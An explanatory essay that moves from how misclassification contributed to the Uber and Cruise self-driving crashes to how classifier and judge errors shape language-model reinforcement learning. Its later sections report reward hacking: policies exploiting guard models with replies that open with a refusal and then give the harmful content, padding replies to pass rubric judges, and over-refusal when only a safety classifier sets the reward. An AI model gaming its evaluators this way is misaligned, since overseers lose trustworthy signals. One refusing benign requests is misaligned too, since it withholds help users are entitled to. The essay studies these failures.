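On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The SUV was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software.

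The SUV detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previously recorded positions (its tracking history) and from a goal that depended on the label.

The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross the road if it kept labelling them as pedestrians while it measured their movement. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", which it treated as stationary and ignored unless they were directly in the SUV's path.

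Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. If a person's label changed from "vehicle" to "other", the software made its predictions as if the person had just appeared.

### The last six seconds

The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The labels and predictions then changed as follows:

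| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, along the left lane when the label persisted |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
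| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane, directly in its path |

The woman was crossing the road from the SUV's left to its right, but none of these predictions showed her crossing. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her on the right, which would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking in that direction. By 1.2 seconds that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

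Her earlier positions were enough to predict the collision. She was about 10 feet from the median when the sensors first detected her. When she entered the left lane 1.7 seconds later, she was about 20 feet from it, judging by the NTSB's lane widths. That is a brisk walking pace of about 6 feet per second, at which she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in another 2.3 seconds and reach the SUV's lane about 1.6 seconds before the SUV arrived. The sensors placed her partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before impact. When she entered the left lane, the SUV was 243 feet away, and braking within the software's normal limits would have stopped it in roughly 140 feet.

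The NTSB gave three reasons for the wrong predictions: the software discarded the woman's history, never labelled her correctly, and had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. These reasons are hard to separate. If the software had labelled her a pedestrian throughout, it could have predicted the crossing from her movement, even without a goal. A constant label of "bicycle" would have preserved her history, but the software might still have predicted that she would follow the lane, as it did whenever a label lasted long enough.

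### The one-second wait before braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it added this wait because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The supervisor was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the software gave no alert when the wait began.

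After the wait, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

The wait did less damage than its length suggests, because the limit on how fast braking could increase was also very strict. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. By 1.2 seconds before impact, most of the chance to avoid a serious collision had gone, much of it while the software was changing labels.

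The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software turned it off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With its system on, the SUV avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. But it suggests that a car can prevent most of the harm without predicting a pedestrian's path several seconds ahead.

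### The supervisor and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the supervisor, visually distracted by a personal phone, failed to monitor the road and the software. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The supervisor looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the collision.

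The board also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of supervisors and failure to guard against their growing complacency, and traced all three to a weak safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

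The board covered the labels and the discarded history under a separate finding, that Uber did not adequately manage the risks from its software's known limitations, and left them out of its statement of probable cause. It considered errors of this kind normal in experimental software, so it put great weight on having other safeguards. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and its training for supervisors included pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

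### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross at any point along the road. Uber removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking even when it would only reduce the force of a collision, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. A camera now checks whether the person in the driver's seat is watching the road.

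Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, this version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. But the NTSB notes that this version contained other changes too, so the simulation doesn't show which change fixed the failure. Because the new version labelled her correctly, the simulation also gives little indication of what the old classifier would have done with the tracking history restored.

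### A side impact in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted copy of the analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent found that the collision software classified each impact as front, rear, left or right, and that this class helped determine how the car responded. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The software classified this one as a side impact, so the car responded less severely and tried to stop in the outermost lane.

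The software located the impact by checking where it had been tracking objects just before contact. The pedestrian was lying on the road, largely hidden from the lidar, which could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software had no consistent track of her, so it placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. A second label, for the edge of the car's lane on its map, was wrong and contributed to the movement. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there.

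Unlike in Tempe, the pedestrian's own label did not affect what the car did after the impact. Her classification had become intermittent after the Nissan hit her, but the collision software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, so it responded to a pedestrian and an unidentified object in the same way. Having fewer categories protected the decision from an unstable label because the merged category received the more cautious treatment.

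Other evidence could have corrected the "side impact" label. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped because the software treated a difference in its wheel speeds as a fault in the car.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car had enough recent data to suggest that it had hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, so it should have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

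Koopman also advises readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible. This is a good reason to doubt Exponent's conclusion that the first impact may have been unavoidable. Exponent itself calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent its first braking command about half a second after she landed. The finding that the software misjudged the side of the impact is more credible, because it attributes the dragging to Cruise's own product.

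In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the October collision. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation after Cruise had stopped operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

### What class probabilities might have changed

A planner doesn't have to commit to one label before it predicts a path. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) describes a forecasting method that uses the probability of every class for each road user, together with their past positions and speeds, to predict a distribution over future paths. In its simplest form, such a forecast would be a weighted average:

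p(path) = Σ p(c) p(path | c, history), summed over the classes c

Suppose a classifier rates an object 41% vehicle, 39% other and 20% pedestrian, and a moment later 39% vehicle, 41% other and 20% pedestrian. The hard label changes from "vehicle" to "other", and Uber's old software would have dropped the tracking history from its prediction. The weighted forecast would barely change. It would still give 20% weight to what a pedestrian with that history would do. For someone who had been walking steadily across the road, that could mean walking into the SUV's lane, and a 20% chance of hitting a person is enough reason to slow down.

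These probabilities are invented, and the NTSB's timeline gives only the labels. If the classifier had given "pedestrian" a probability close to zero throughout, the weighted forecast would have been wrong too. The forecast would also have needed a model of how pedestrians behave away from crosswalks. Uber's fix was to keep the tracking history when the label changed, which recovers the most useful evidence in this case without using probabilities.

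For the Cruise car, the more important question is how certain the software should have been before it moved. Suppose that staying still unnecessarily has a penalty of 1, because the car blocks traffic, and that moving after a frontal impact has an extra penalty of 1,000, because a person may be underneath. The cutoff formula a / (a + b) then gives 1/1,001, so the car should stay still if the chance of a frontal impact is above about 0.1%. A classifier that was 99% sure of a side impact would still leave a 1% chance of a frontal one, ten times the cutoff. Using the probability would have helped only if the software had compared it with a cutoff like this and had not been almost certain of a side impact. A simpler rule, that the car never moves by itself after hitting a person or an unidentified object, would have kept it still without any estimate of where the impact was.

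## Content classifiers as rewards for language models

The errors behind those two crashes arose by chance, but training a language model in effect searches for classifier errors. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including harmful replies that a classifier rates as safe. A content classifier estimates whether a text is toxic, refuses a request or breaks a policy. Developers built many of these classifiers to moderate forums or screen chatbots, and later reused them in training.

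If p is the probability that a reply is harmful, the simplest soft reward is

r = 1 − p

The probability that a reply is harmless equals the expected reward when a harmless reply is worth 1 and a harmful one 0. *ThinkSafe* (2026) obtains this probability from a guard model, a language model trained to screen requests and replies, by comparing the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe". The reward in *Text Detoxification* (2025) includes a classifier's probability that a rewritten sentence is non-toxic and a measure of how well the sentence keeps its original meaning.

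A classifier's output can be rounded in three places. A threshold at 0.5 gives every reply with p below 0.5 a reward of 1. A classifier with several categories may report only the most probable one, and the developer assigns that category a fixed reward or penalty. The rounding is harder to notice when developers use a classifier's verdicts to train a preference model, a network that learns to score replies from pairs in which the better reply is labelled. The model's scores look continuous, but if the labels recorded only which reply was better, the training data didn't show which comparisons were close.

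### What strict toxicity filters removed

Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, was an early standard. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to check their models' output and remove harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). It will close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its score is the probability that a comment is toxic, so a comment scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not necessarily more severe.

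In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when developers push such scores very low. They removed high-scoring documents from a model's training data, filtered its output with a second classifier, and steered its internal state away from text that a third classifier would classify as toxic. The output filter and the steering both search for text that a classifier scores as harmless, though none of the three methods is reinforcement learning.

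The strictest data filter removed every document that scored above 0.05, whether it scored 0.06 or 0.99, and left only 22% of the collection. Only 0.6% of the original documents scored 0.5 or more, so the classifier had rated nearly everything the filter discarded as probably harmless.

With harmless prompts, the chance that the classifier scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5 fell from 44% to 1% under the strongest combinations of methods. Human raters agreed that average toxicity had fallen. But after strong filtering or steering, they judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Among the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest data filter, 30% contained the word "gay".

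This can happen even if the model hasn't learned to exploit the classifier. Once most of the toxic text is gone, false alarms make up more of what the classifier still flags, just as bad replies made up most of a judge's passes when good replies were rare. Lowering the score further may then remove mostly harmless text.

Filtering the training data worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Welbl and colleagues measured this by loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Loss also rose more for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. A very low threshold probably makes such biases worse. If mentioning a group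 raises a document's score from 0.03 to 0.06, a filter with a threshold of 0.05 removes the document because of that small difference.

The classifier also overstated the remaining problem. After the strictest data filter, it flagged at least one of 25 continuations for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference between the two groups. Reward models that developers now use show similar biases. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models matched human preferences 4% less often on African American Language and tended to steer conversations towards White Mainstream English.

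### Soft labels and clamped labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a preference model on a language model's judgements. They showed this "feedback model" a written principle and two replies, A and B, and asked which reply was less harmful. They used its probabilities for the answers "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to 1, as the training label.

Let q be the resulting probability that A is better. A preference model usually learns scores whose difference reproduces that probability:

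score(A) − score(B) = ln( q / (1 − q) )

A should score 0.2 higher than B when q is 0.55, and 4.6 higher when q is 0.99. A hard label sets q to 1, and no finite gap is large enough to match that, so training keeps pushing the scores apart no matter how doubtful the original judgement was.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, though this was a qualitative judgement and they give no figures. They suspect soft labels worked better because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

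The advantage disappeared when Bai and colleagues asked the feedback model to reason step by step before answering. The written reasoning usually stated which reply was better, so the probabilities the model then gave the answer letters were close to 0 or 1. As with GPT-4o's narrower scores after reasoning, those probabilities reflected only the argument the model had just written. Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8 rather than sampling several lines of reasoning for each pair. This helped slightly, and clamping to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

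Clamping doesn't restore the lost uncertainty. If nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is still one of two values, 0.4 or 0.6. Clamping does reduce the score gap that the preference model is trained to produce, to at most 0.41, so the improvement seems to come from giving each judgement less weight. The preference model also learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, so clamping probably gave those more relative weight. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) used clamped probabilities for the opposite purpose, to train a model to write toxic text that stays coherent.

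Clamping and soft labels did not prevent reward hacking. With too much training, policies became overly harsh or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

### Rewards from simple propositions

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided the judgement into smaller questions. A grader model estimates the probability that each of a set of propositions is true of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". The total reward for a reply c to a prompt p is

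R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a probability, either for one proposition or for a combination such as "ideal refusal", and wᵢ is its weight. If "judgemental" had a weight of −2, a reply with a probability of 0.45 would lose 0.9 and a reply with a probability of 0.05 would lose 0.1. With a threshold at 0.5, neither reply would lose anything.

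The weights come from pairs of synthetic replies whose correct order follows from the written policy. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimises

max( 0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply) )

This is zero only when the better reply scores at least 1 higher than the other. The weights therefore account for the helpfulness reward, which might otherwise favour a detailed answer to a dangerous request.

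Members of the research team rated the results without knowing which model had written each reply:

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based rewards avoided most of the over-refusal that came with human safety ratings, but the resulting policies were somewhat less safe. Mu and colleagues didn't test a version with thresholded propositions, so it is unknown how much the probabilities contributed. The grader's accuracy clearly mattered. The smallest of four graders was right on 44% of propositions and the largest on 94%. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests and were about as safe.

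An earlier version of the model trained on human ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation and had a "perfect" safety score. Only a third of the safe requests in its preference data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

### When refusing earns full marks

Over-refusal is often a sign that the reward measures the wrong category. One can check by asking whether a perfect classifier would have given the same reward. If so, the policy hasn't exploited a classifier error, and replacing labels with probabilities won't solve the problem.

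The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on only harmful prompts. The model received a hard reward of 1 if a guard model labelled both its reasoning and its answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. Without step-by-step reasoning, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. If that rate covers the whole test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts, the model refused at least 64% of the benign ones.

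Two models not used in the reward rated 99.7% and 100% of the trained model's replies as safe, so the guard model was right to classify them as safe. A soft reward would also have favoured refusals, since a refusal is almost certainly safe. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), a small model trained only on a guard model's feedback also ended up refusing nearly everything, although larger models improved according to a language-model judge.

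The usual remedy is to lower the reward for refusals. *AlphaAlign* (2025) gives them no reward when the request is benign. The Qwen Team tried a second reward, which used a helpfulness score but capped it at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe replies. Refusals then fell to 5.3%. One outside model rated 98.1% of replies safe and the other only 86.5%. This gap probably reflects different standards for safety rather than exploitation, since the same two models differed by even more before training, at 64.7% and 47.5%.

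Where to draw the line between safe and unsafe content depends on policy as much as accuracy. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. On one benchmark of prompts, treating "controversial" as unsafe raised the largest version's F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) from 76.0 to 91.4. On another benchmark with more permissive rules, it lowered the score from 81.3 to 68.8. A probability of 0.5 doesn't distinguish uncertainty about what a reply means from disagreement about whether to allow it.

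Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, changed the category itself. OpenAI had trained earlier models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. One of them, o3, answered a neutrally worded question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, then refused a more suspicious request for the same details. The new reward for a reply is

r = h × s

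where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Minor violations get intermediate values of s, and a useful refusal can still score well on h. Unlike Perspective's score, s measures how serious a violation is and not only how likely.

In a controlled comparison on 2,000 prompts, outside reviewers rated 90% of replies from the model trained this way as safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe replies fell by a third. The new training changed both what the reward measured and how finely it graded replies, so the comparison doesn't show how much either change contributed. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports that a denser safety reward mostly increased helpfulness, while safety stayed similar or fell slightly.

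### One judge, with and without a threshold

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, November 2026) does isolate the effect of the threshold. Lee, Moon and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using a commercial judge called Jev that returns the probability p that a reply is harmful. On harmful prompts, one version of the reward was 1 − p, and the other was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Each version had two runs and included a separate term that penalised refusals of other prompts.

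They paid particular attention to harmful replies that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence. To estimate how common these were, they used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which played no part in the reward:

| | Probability, run 1 | Probability, run 2 | Threshold, run 1 | Threshold, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently passed harm, first 50 steps | 1.48% | 1.74% | 2.41% | 2.00% |
| Confidently passed harm, steps 150–299 | 0.54% | 1.30% | 3.93% | 3.74% |
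| Successful attacks on HarmBench after training | 4.0% | 15.3% | 16.3% | 16.7% |

The first two rows give shares of all replies to harmful prompts. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests on which the untrained model failed 28.7% of the time. Someone looking only at HarmBench would have concluded that the thresholded reward worked, even though harmful replies that its judge confidently missed were becoming more common.

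Part of the explanation may be that the threshold gave GRPO a learning signal less often. All eight replies had the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts with the threshold, compared with 70–75% with probabilities. Even if every reply in a group passes, the probability reward favours one at 0.01 over one at 0.06, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges that small difference. A stricter threshold would probably not have been enough, because these confident misses pass at any cutoff above 0.07.

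The evidence is limited. Lee and colleagues tested the thresholded version on only one model and with one cutoff, 0.5. In a later breakdown, the increase was statistically significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, and with a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, the change on those prompts was not significant. Qwen3Guard also seems to overcount harmful replies. Human annotators checked 60 replies from two other runs, which used the probability reward. Qwen3Guard had flagged these replies as unsafe or controversial, and Jev had passed them with high confidence. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of them. Nobody audited the thresholded runs, but if a similar proportion of flagged replies there were harmful, the rise of about 1.6 percentage points would shrink to roughly 0.2.

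The probability reward made Llama less helpful, but adding a helpfulness score on other prompts reversed this. When Lee and colleagues trained a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the probability reward alone, its refusal rate on a set of safe but suspicious-looking prompts rose from 18% to 48% in one run and to 77% in the other.

### Errors that the probability doesn't reveal

Soft rewards also failed to stop what looks like real exploitation of classifier error. Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open guard model, and kept the reward as a probability. With gpt-oss-120b judging harm, harmful replies that the classifier confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of replies to harmful prompts in one run, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, though the second increase wasn't significant. Most of the replies behind the larger increase began with a refusal and then supplied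 what the user had asked for. A perfect classifier would have given them a low reward, so the fault lies with the classifier, not the category. But no human checked these replies, and Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of 310 as unsafe.

Other judges often miss the same harmful replies. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3, another guard model, missed 15 of those 30, but would have missed only about three if the two models' errors were independent. In the audit after training, ten confidently passed replies were harmful according to the final human label. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

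Some of these may not be errors. The two annotators often disagreed, and none of the ten replies was labeled harmful by both.

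## Rubrics marked pass or fail by a language-model judge

A content classifier rates a reply as a whole, while a judge with a rubric decides each criterion separately. A prompt often has about 30 criteria, and the reward is the sum of the results. An error on one criterion changes the reward only a little, but if the judge makes the same error on many prompts, the policy can learn to exploit it every time.

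Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward for a reply as

R = [ Σ wₖ gₖ (criteria with wₖ > 0) + Σ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ) (criteria with wₖ < 0) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is the judge's verdict, 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria for things a reply should avoid have negative weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had already defined a reward using weighted criteria, each scored 0 or 1.

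Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller has three criteria: stating the maximum daily dose (weight 5), naming the drugs it interacts with and explaining why (weight 3), and recommending it for infants (weight −2). A reply states the dose, names the drugs without explaining the interaction, and doesn't mention infants. It earns 5 points for the dose and 2 for not recommending the drug for infants, so its reward should be (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge passes the second criterion anyway, the reward is 1.0, and adding the explanation would not raise it.

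### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

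A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the verdicts but played no part in training. On replies from the untrained model, the training judges differed from the panel's majority as follows:

| Judge | Wrong passes, medicine | Wrong fails, medicine | Wrong passes, science | Wrong fails, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
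| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These figures are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how often a pass is wrong. The panel gave the untrained model about 30% of the available weight in science. If the panel's majority also passed about 30% of the criteria, the weak judge passed about 45%, and 44% of its passes were wrong before training began.

To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues tested each policy every 25 steps on the same 300 prompts per subject. They looked only at new passes, meaning criteria that the training judge passed at this test but not at the previous one, and defined

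exploitation rate = weight of new passes that all three panel members reject / weight of all new passes

The rate is conservative because a pass counts as wrong only when every panel member disagrees with the training judge.

### How the wrong passes grew

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In larger versions of the same model (14 and 32 billion parameters) trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

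The rate can rise even if the policy doesn't find more wrong passes at each test. Real improvements may have run out, leaving wrong passes as a larger share of the new ones. But the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end of training, while the panel's reward for the medical run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, so most of the later gains appeared only in the weak judge's verdicts.

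An outside test agrees. HealthBench scores replies to medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians, and here GPT-4.1 did the grading, on 1,000 conversations:

| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.280 | 0.277 |
| Strong judge | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.313 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a loss of 25%, but the scores they list give 19%.) Each configuration had only one training run, so the size of this decline is uncertain.

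The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of replies graded by medical and science experts, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, with F1 scores of around 80 out of 100. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, a smaller gap than the exploitation rates might suggest. One possible reason is that the replies came from GPT-4 models that nobody had trained to score well with a judge. Another is that the panel may be stricter than the experts on some criteria, in which case some of the passes it counted as wrong were reasonable.

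Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning sign that needs no judge. The policy writes ten replies to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. They then compare how probable the policy finds those same replies with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [ log p(reply | prompt) − log p(reply | prompt, rubric) ]

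They divide each log-probability by the length of the reply. Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it would with it. In each of the four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak judge's reward gave no sign of that peak, so anyone relying on it would have kept training.

### What the judges passed by mistake

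Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong new passes from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why each one had happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The criterion has several parts and the reply meets only some of them | 36.0% |
| The judge treats something the reply left unsaid as if it were there | 34.6% |
| The judge accepts a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the exact claim | 29.4% |

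In the most common specific failure, which made up 32.9% of all cases, the judge passed a criterion that required two things when the reply contained only one, as in the painkiller example, where the explanation was missing. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types appeared in nearly the same proportions with both judges, in both subjects and throughout training.

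GPT-5.4 was also a member of the panel and was instructed to explain why the judge had been fooled. It had no option to conclude that the judge was right, so these figures describe how the judge and panel differed but don't establish which was correct.

### Whether rounding caused the errors

Rounding could explain why a half-met criterion was recorded as a full pass, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure the judges' confidence. The judge returned a short explanation and a true or false verdict for each criterion, and the researchers neither read the probabilities behind the verdicts nor repeated the judgments. The error rates are compatible with very different amounts of doubt. If 44% of the weak judge's passes in science were wrong, the judge may have been well calibrated and given its passes an average probability of 0.56. A soft reward would then have nearly halved the credit for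 them. The judge may instead have given every pass a probability of 0.98, in which case a soft reward would have changed almost nothing.

The judge may also be certain that the reply meets only part of the criterion, because it names the drugs but doesn't explain the interaction. The verdict then hides how much of the criterion the reply met, which a "partly met" grade could record but a probability might not. The grading instructions required an answer of "false" if any part of a criterion was unmet, with an exception for lists of examples, so a judge that followed them would have failed the reply without needing finer grades.

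*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that doubt is common in rubric rewards. A judge repeated each verdict five times, and criteria with unstable verdicts supplied more than 40% of the learning signal on HealthBench. Such instability could inflate the exploitation rate, since a verdict that changes from fail to pass by chance counts as a new pass even if the reply is no better. But chance alone can't explain the weak judge's rising reward, because about as many verdicts would change from pass to fail.

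Mahmoud and colleagues show that policies exploit a judge's errors, but not that rounding caused those errors. Testing whether it did would require training against the same judge with and without a threshold, as Lee and colleagues did with their content classifier. Weighting the reward by the judge's confidence would help only with errors made with low confidence.

### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

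Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward a worse reply if the rubric leaves something out. On 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it graded without them.

Without the rubrics, the panel's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were:

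| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a reply should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more claims, including more false ones.

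The rubric-free comparison had its own bias towards short replies. Under its instructions, the panel was to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate reply. That standard is sensible, but it makes the panel more likely to prefer the untrained model. In a version of the comparison that GPT-5.4 graded alone, the stronger judge did reduce the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

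*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributes it more to adding up the verdicts than to gaps in the rubric. Each criterion earns a fixed number of points, so a policy can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points on easy, less important criteria. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", a policy trained in the usual way replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for that case, one of which was that the reply should not bury the referral in verbose text.

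The experiments trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on physician-written criteria not used in training. Its score on these criteria fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 after. Grouping the training criteria without rewording them, and giving credit for a group only if the reply met every criterion in it, raised the final score to 34.9. Cutting the length of replies by 42% raised it only to 27.1. A version with rewritten groups reached 36.8, and giving each group four levels of credit instead of pass or fail made little difference, with a score of 36.3. Adding up credit for individual criteria is therefore part of the problem, but all of these policies still scored far below the untrained model.

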